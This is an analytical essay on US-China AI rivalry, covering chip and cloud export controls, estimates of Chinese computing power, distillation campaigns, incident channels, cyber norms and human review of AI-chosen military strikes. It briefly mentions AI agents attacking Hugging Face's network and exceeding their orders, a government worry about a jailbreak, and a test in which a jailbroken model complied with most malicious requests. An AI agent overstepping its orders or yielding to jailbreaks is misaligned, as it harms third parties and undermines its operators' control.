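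Biological defence can look threatening for similar reasons. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it worked. American officials called this defensive, but some experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States would surely have been alarmed by a similar project in Russia. Vaccines that a government reserves for its own soldiers could protect an army about to use the disease, so vaccines it offers to other countries are easier to accept. A government can also share software patches with its rival and lose little, except when a patch fixes a flaw that its own intelligence agencies want to exploit.

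## Export controls and other ways to deny capability

Denial limits a rival's capability without its consent. Under arms control, both sides give something up and verify that the other has done so, whereas the United States can refuse to sell chips to China without signing an agreement or admitting inspectors. But because China has promised nothing, it has no duty to stop Chinese firms from smuggling chips.

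### Where a control can act

Denial works only where a country and its allies supply something that the rival cannot easily replace. Advanced AI depends on several such things, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. Data centres use AI chips or rent them out, developers train models on them, and customers use most of the strongest models over the internet without receiving the weights.

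| Stage | American control in December 2026 | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and memory | Limits on the most advanced machines and on high-bandwidth memory | Older machines, stockpiles, smuggled memory |
| Finished chips | Licences, with case-by-case review of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Smuggling |
| Rented computing | Licences for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Hidden ownership, small contracts |
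| Access to models | Companies' own bans, and occasional government orders | Proxy accounts, distillation |
| Model weights | None specific to weights since November | Theft, open release |

Controls on chipmaking equipment take effect slowly but are hard to evade. They can hold back a country's chip factories for years, but they don't affect chips the country already has, and they hinder medical research as much as weapons. Restrictions on access to a model can work within hours and target a single dangerous system, though a customer may get around them with a borrowed account.

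In December 2024, the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The controls on chipmaking equipment have gaps. Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that the Dutch manufacturer ASML keeps its most advanced lithography machines out of China, but Chinese buyers can still get some less advanced ones.

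### The American rules in late 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, an independent tester in the United States must examine the chips, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff as the chips pass through the country.

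Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to restrict this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

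Running at half capacity, 750 H100s could do about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in six months, or 6 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A Chinese developer could not easily combine several such contracts, because the rule treats data centres that share a workload as one. It could more easily hide who owns the company that rents the chips, so the rule depends on data centres checking their customers. If a centre won't provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

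In June the government had applied export law to finished models. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version of the same technology with more safeguards for public use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government gave no details in writing but seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which other companies' models could also do.

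The ban lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and to report malicious use of its models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement. The order shows that a government can cut off a model quickly, but it was a crude measure because American defenders lost the tool along with everyone else.

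Companies also deny access on their own initiative. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving firms majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. An executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Model weights now have less legal protection than access does. The November rule repealed a Biden-era control on exporting weights, which the government had never enforced. Keeping weights from a rival therefore depends mainly on each developer's security.

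### How much computing power China has

The controls have had their clearest effect on Chinese chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's output would equal the arithmetic speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. Huawei's production also depends partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

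Satellite pictures of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, give separate evidence of the shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) measured the rooftop cooling units, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which chips Huawei had available to fill them. They put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and the top of the range is only about 12 percent. Cottier and Bye found only two other sites in China likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

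A site of this size is still big enough to train a dangerous model. Horinger could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four weeks if it used all its chips at half their capacity. In practice it would probably take longer, because Huawei's software gets less out of each chip. China can therefore still train such a model under the controls, but they limit how many it can train and how many copies it can run at once, which matters for a large cyber campaign.

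China also has far more computing power than Huawei's sites suggest. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports Institute for Progress estimates that China's total will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 percent of the 2027 total on American-designed chips. These totals include computing rented abroad, 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2027. If the November rule ended all this renting and nothing replaced it, China would still have 6 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about 30 percent more than its total in 2026.

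These totals are rough because nobody has a reliable figure for smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate based on what Chinese developers need was almost the same. ChinaTalk trusts the number only to within a factor of ten, and names smuggling and remote access as the largest unknowns. In one alleged scheme, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If half that money paid for H100s at $31,000 each, the servers would have held about 40,000 of them, or half of Horinger's computing power.

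China is short of AI chips of any quality. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, has nevertheless argued that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI because it has cheap energy and can connect many weaker chips. Huawei does connect more chips in each system than Nvidia does. But ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that Huang's figure for China's share of the world's "mainstream" chips, 60 percent, includes chips in cars and washing machines.

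### China's refusal of H200s and its use of domestic chips

China turned away many chips, which seems strange if it is so short of them. About 600,000 H200s, with over seven times Horinger's computing power, were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October, but said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said China had largely refused deliveries even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

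The weak demand was Beijing's choice. The government wants companies to use Chinese chips, and has told new data centres with state funding to use nothing else. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* reports that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others had ordered about 6 million of a different Nvidia chip, worth about $70 billion in total, but expected to receive only about 1 percent of them in the following months because Nvidia could not make enough.

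Some Chinese companies already use Chinese chips for AI. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because the work can be divided among many small groups of chips. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips are beginning to power training too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

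Chinese models trail American ones by much less than Chinese chips trail American chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Votes on everyday questions are a poor measure of the ability to carry out an attack, and Kimi K3 did much worse than American models on the British and American cyber tests. Even so, the Institute for Progress puts the overall gap at only 6.5 months and credits distillation with keeping it small.

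### Distillation as a way around the controls

Distillation gives a company some of the benefit of chips it could not buy. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and described a grey market of intermediaries that route requests around American companies' restrictions on users in China.

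Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic has since reported further campaigns by seven laboratories. These campaigns targeted its generally available models, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Keeping a model with dangerous cyber skills off general sale therefore also helps protect it from copying.

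China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day as having no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had distilled Chinese models. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, but remained open to government talks. The technique is common, as the ministry says, but that does not answer the charge about fake accounts. The ministry's legal argument has some force, since Anthropic has asked Congress to make clear that such campaigns are illegal.

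The American response has so far been limited. A White House memorandum in April promised to share information about the campaigns and help companies coordinate, which Lawfare found underwhelming. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. That may be true of copying alone, but a rival can attack without being ahead. If it is six months late in acquiring a model that writes working exploits, it can still use the model against everyone who has not patched their software by then.

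### The argument that controls buy time

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for tighter denial. It argues that China has talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but mainly lacks computing power. Better methods cannot make up for the shortage, the paper says, because finding them takes experiments that also need computing power. It expects the American advantage to grow once models help to build their successors. If the United States stopped China from smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models, Anthropic thinks it could secure the lead of 12 to 24 months described in the paper's better scenario. A model released in 2028 with a large jump in ability, comparable to Mythos Preview's, would then have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030.

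Anthropic expects such a lead to ease the pressure on companies to skip safety tests, make governments less afraid to regulate, and give Beijing more reason to cooperate. It also argues that the lead would keep less careful developers from the frontier. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic says China's armed forces already buy DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

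This evidence is a good reason to worry about strong Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, whose safeguards anyone can remove. It does not show that American companies would become more careful if China fell behind, since they also compete with each other. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer, and he questions the paper's timing. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 the company had moved the date to 2028.

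The case for denial depends partly on when AI changes the balance of power, because the benefits of denial come early and many of its drawbacks come late. If the decisive years are 2027 and 2028, it may not matter much that China has its own advanced chip industry in 2035. If the change takes a decade or more, as Ding expects, the United States could use up its control over the supply chain before it needs that control most.

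### Self-reliance, monitoring and the chance of an agreement

Ding warns that controls push China to make its own advanced chips and build supply chains that future controls cannot affect. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on this before the controls began. The H200s in Hong Kong are evidence for Anthropic's view, because Beijing kept out American chips that Washington was willing to sell. They are also evidence against Huang's argument that selling to China would keep Chinese competitors from taking the market. But earlier controls may be part of why Beijing no longer wants to depend on American suppliers.

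China is still a long way from self-reliance in AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Together, these gaps mean that Huawei, using only Chinese memory, would produce about 1/(11 × 9), or 1 percent, of Nvidia's computing power in 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, it would reach about 11 percent. The forecast depends on continued limits on chipmaking equipment. It becomes less certain after 2030, when Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically to make up for its less advanced factories.

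Lifting the controls would have a much faster effect than keeping them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

The objection about monitoring is harder to answer. A chip register, or hardware that reports its own use, is easiest to set up while both countries buy from the same few manufacturers. Once China makes its own chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well. Ding says tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, particularly if on-chip monitoring proves useful, though he accepts that the controls may be justified anyway.

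Controls also give owners a reason to hide the chips they have. The two estimates of China's computing power, 4.6 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, differ by about 140 times the size of a hidden cluster that could do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in six months, though some of the difference may be growth between the dates of the estimates. But the November rule also makes foreign data centres find out who ultimately owns their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters must keep records of these checks, which could later help to verify an agreement. The rule may therefore make monitoring easier in Malaysia but harder in China.

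Recent evidence is mixed on whether controls make agreement less likely. China promised unspecified countermeasures against the November rule, and it regards American restrictions as an attempt to monopolise AI. Yet the rule took effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and it did not prevent the understanding on military AI that Bessent reported, though that understanding required little of China. A limit on training would require much more of the side with fewer chips, and Beijing could reasonably suspect that it had the same purpose as the controls.

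### Controls as a bargaining chip

The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for limits it can verify. This would give China something to gain from an agreement and to lose by cheating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, a payoff of 12 from cheating required a 50 percent chance of detection per period. If access to chips raised the value of restraint from 3 to 4, the required chance would fall to (12 − 4)/27, or about 30 percent.

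The same chips could also help China to cheat. If they raised the gain from cheating from 12 to 17.5, the necessary chance would return to 50 percent, and with any larger gain the offer would weaken the agreement. Rented computing is therefore a better offer than chips. The operator of a data centre in a third country can record what a customer does and cut it off if it breaks the agreement, whereas chips already in China would keep working.

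The H200 sales were a poor test of this idea because Washington asked for a tariff, not restraint. They still show that Beijing may reject an offer it sees as a way to keep China dependent. China would also have reason to doubt Washington's commitment to a bargain, since the United States went from restriction to licensed sales and back to tighter controls within a year. The June settlement with Anthropic is closer to what a bargain would require, because it restored access in return for specific commitments and included a right to withdraw access if the company broke them. But Anthropic is subject to American law, and China would want a similar right to respond if the United States broke its word.

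Many supporters of controls would not want to trade them away. If denial keeps the American lead large enough to be safe, relaxing the controls in exchange for a promise could leave the United States worse off even if China complied. The offer makes more sense to someone who thinks the lead will shrink anyway. China will probably value the offer less once its own factories can supply what it needs.

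## Norms, talks and incident channels

The United States and China have so far agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about AI incidents and, according to the American side, to keep people involved in major military actions. They have not agreed to exchange chips for limits on AI. None of the existing commitments comes with inspectors or penalties, so their value depends on whether promises that nobody checks can change what governments do.

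A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how states should behave. A political declaration is a public, legally non-binding statement of what governments intend to do, such as the declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023 without China. A confidence-building measure reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons. A binding rule is a legal duty that a state has accepted, usually by treaty, so other parties have legal grounds to respond if the state breaks it. These categories can overlap. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 legally bound the American and Soviet navies, but it limited neither fleet and mostly set rules for how ships should signal and keep clear of each other.

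### How commitments work without inspection

Reputation gives governments some reason to keep their promises, especially clear, public ones. It is a weak restraint on secret AI programmes, because breaking a promise damages a government's reputation only if others find out.

Shared expectations help even when governments don't care about each other's opinion. If warships normally keep a certain distance, captains can avoid starting a fight by mistake by keeping it, and they know something is wrong when another ship comes closer. As in the assurance game, each side gains from following the rule as long as the other does.

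Armed forces write rules into manuals and practise them in exercises so that soldiers follow them under fire out of habit, without asking whether the enemy would do the same. Engineers can similarly build a weapon that waits for a person's approval, but they can remove that step with a software update much faster than an army can retrain its soldiers.

Fear of accidents can restrain a state whatever its rival does. A general who doubts that AI can tell a real missile attack from a false alarm has good reason to require an officer's approval before any launch. Hotlines rely on the same fear, since they help only if both sides want to avoid an accidental war.

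### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary agreed with the White House's on this point. The promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch missiles. It also does not limit what AI may do before the decision. If AI produces a warning of attack and ranks the options, a president with ten minutes to respond still makes the decision.

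The dialogue and the incident channel came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both, and the White House described them in similar terms. But the governments differed over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying only that it respected the American wording. The difference does no harm in a press release, but if an agreement required each side to report "super intelligence incidents", a government could argue that an ordinary hacking agent was not superintelligent.

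The two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in November differ much more. The American claim comes mainly from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the understanding in two ways. Frudd (2026) quotes him in *Bessent* as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. An army could obey the second, narrower version by having a general approve an operation once and then letting software choose targets for weeks. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them.

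Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports no agreement on military AI, only Xi's general call for human control of the technology. China may have accepted more in private, but it could later deny having promised anything about weapons without contradicting its own record.

| Commitment | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
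|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | People control the decision to use them | The same | AI's part in warnings and advice |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The same | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| Military action, November 2026 | A person takes part in any major operation | Xi called for human control of AI in general | "Major", "involved", and whether China agreed to a military rule |

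China's commerce ministry counts a September meeting within the regular trade talks as the first round of the US-China AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led that meeting. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had set the next round for 27 November, and a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as planned three days before that date. By early December, no report had emerged that it took place, though the officials may have met quietly.

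Earlier that month, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Abiri wants them to discuss what developers must do before release, which would bring the talks closer to actual limits.

Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks gives it senior officials who meet often, but also exposes it to trade disputes. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that on 1 December Beijing accused Washington of "smearing" its business environment. Beijing had already called the new American limits on rented computing "economic coercion". Trump and Xi still expected to meet in Miami later that month.

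### Confidence-building and the Cold War record

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks the more useful question is whether they can make the rivals less opaque to each other and an accidental clash less likely to escalate.

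By this standard, the talks can do some good without first solving the problem of cheating. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing similarly says in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that an alert system requires the US and China to recognise that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. Hopes for anything stronger are low. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

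Lonergan looks to American and Soviet confidence-building measures for guidance, but she expects both the rivalry and the technology to raise new problems. The Cold War record is somewhat encouraging. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a hotline the next year. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the June 1967 war, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading toward the ship were going to investigate, and Soviet observers could compare the message with what the aircraft did.

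Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet naval officers also met every year to review complaints in private. Dangerous manoeuvres continued, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. These measures did not stop the arms race either, which is to be expected if Lonergan is right about their purpose.

Channels between the United States and China have often failed when they were most needed. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have rarely used it since. A working group from the two defence ministries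 met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, but the Pentagon announced no specific agreements. Wang Zichen of the Centre for China and Globalisation is more hopeful in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), where he sees the emphasis on military contacts and working-level talks as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

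### What an incident channel could do

The channel would be most obviously useful after an incident like the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Suppose similar agents got into the network of a Chinese power company. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the intrusion was not deliberate. A phone call might not be enough, because a deliberate attacker would also say it was an accident.

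Suppose Chinese officials think an incident is equally likely to be an attack or an accident. They expect Washington to report an accident 80 percent of the time, and to send a false report as cover for an attack 40 percent of the time. If a message arrives, the probability of an attack falls from 50 percent to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33 percent. If none arrives, it rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent. These invented figures show that a channel can also increase suspicion, because silence looks worse once there is an agreed way to report accidents.

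A message would be more convincing if it contained something an attacker would not share, such as the agents' activity logs or a way to shut them down. But China could use the same details to learn how American systems work. The same trade-off makes governments reluctant to admit inspectors.

The US government can report an incident only if it knows about it. In July, Hugging Face was already containing an attack by about 700 OpenAI agents when OpenAI contacted it. A channel between governments would therefore be slow unless companies had to tell their own governments about incidents immediately. The Straits Times says the proposal lacks a key element, private-sector involvement.

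The governments also have to decide what to report. Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer the line on each side. Under a broad definition, officials would spend their time on routine hacking, but under a narrow one they might say nothing while they argued over whether an event qualified. The right official depends on the incident, since a finance ministry could explain a market crash but would know little about a swarm of military drones.

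### The UN norms for cyberspace

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary cyber norms for peacetime. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power supply, in violation of international law. They also should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber activity.

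On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors took almost five years to charge Russian military intelligence officers over that attack. They also charged the officers over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did around $10 billion of damage worldwide. Russia denied responsibility.

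Other cases are harder to judge. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, transport and water organisations, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the charge is true, the hackers may not have broken the norm, because it covers damaging infrastructure or impairing its operation, but not gaining access alone.

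There is a little evidence that states comply with the norms. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the criminal gang REvil at the American government's request, as the norm on the use of territory would require. But the United States had also threatened to act itself if Russia did not, and that threat may explain the arrests better than the norm does. Russia invaded Ukraine weeks later, and the cooperation soon ended.

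Nobody can count the attacks that the norms have prevented. Most states have never shut down a foreign power grid, but many of them lack the skill or a reason to do so. The clearest benefit of the norms is that governments can cite an agreed standard when they accuse each other. That standard has not deterred Russia from attacking Ukraine, so there is little reason to expect an unwritten understanding to restrain a hacking unit equipped with AI.

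AI agents also weaken the norm against damaging infrastructure, because it covers only intentional damage. A government could say that its agents had exceeded their orders, and after July that excuse would be plausible. States could close this gap by agreeing that each is responsible for controlling its agents, whatever it intended. They would still have to prove whose agents caused the damage.

### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

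Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

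A binding treaty would be harder to abandon quietly, and many states would have to write it into their own law. But if legal form matters as little as Lamberth and Scharre found, a non-binding text that the United States, Russia and China all followed could achieve more than a treaty that none of them joined.

The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one of these powers can block a treaty there. Other governments could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines in the 1990s. That treaty had more than 160 members before the recent withdrawals. Autonomous weapons would be even harder than landmines to ban without the main military powers, because armies expect them to be more useful.

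A narrow definition could also make a rule ineffective. In 2022 China told the Geneva talks that it considered an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it combined several features, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would require them to give up almost nothing and would leave most real systems legal.

Military programmes are moving faster than the talks. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the US military's use of AI and drones. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that an internal Pentagon memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, more than a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish. China's armed forces also want to use AI to speed up their decisions. By the time a text is ready, both countries may have built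 units and tactics around weapons that the text would restrict.

A country can also bind itself by domestic law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the American armed forces adopt AI. Neither has passed. Such a law would apply whatever China did, and American courts or Congress could enforce it, but it would give Washington no information about how Chinese weapons work.

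### When a person has seconds to decide

A state could keep a promise that a person will approve every strike, yet give that person only seconds for each one. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender had marked in Gaza, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

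Review time matters because a person can correct a machine only after noticing its mistake. In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. Officers who spend ten minutes on each target might catch 80 of the errors, while officers who spend 20 seconds might catch ten. The faster review would therefore result in 90 wrongful strikes instead of 20, even though a person approved every one. But it would take less than six hours of officers' time instead of 167, so an army under pressure has a strong incentive to shorten the review, especially if it thinks the enemy has already done so.

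A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and they would lose the ship if a rule required ten minutes of thought first. They can still make some decisions beforehand, including when to switch the defence system on and what it may fire at. This need for speed does not justify rushing a strike on a building that the army has watched for days.

Whether human approval given within seconds would breach the Shenzhen understanding depends on what "involved" means. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

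| Meaning of "a person is involved" | Is approval in seconds a breach? | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ordered the operation | No | The order |
| Someone approved each strike | No | A record of each approval |
| Someone had the time, information and authority to refuse | Usually | Timings, what the officer saw, and how often officers refused |

Only the last meaning offers much protection against mistakes, but it is also the hardest to check. A low refusal rate could mean that officers approve everything or that the software is usually right. To tell the difference, an army could include deliberately wrong targets in its exercises and count how many its officers reject, though a rival would have to trust the published results.

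Outside observers can see strikes but not the human approvals behind them, though they can sometimes work out the maximum time officers spent on each approval. If intelligence agencies counted 600 drone strikes in 20 minutes and knew that ten officers were approving them, those officers had at most 20 seconds per strike on average. But this estimate fails if the officers approved the targets the night before, and the agencies might not want to reveal how they knew the number of officers.

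The best evidence would come from the attacking state's logs, or from a soldier willing to talk. A state falsely accused of rubber-stamping could clear itself only by showing how it chooses targets. The two states could agree to preserve their logs and give them to a trusted third party after a disputed strike. Someone could still alter the logs, and neither state is likely to hand them over during a war.
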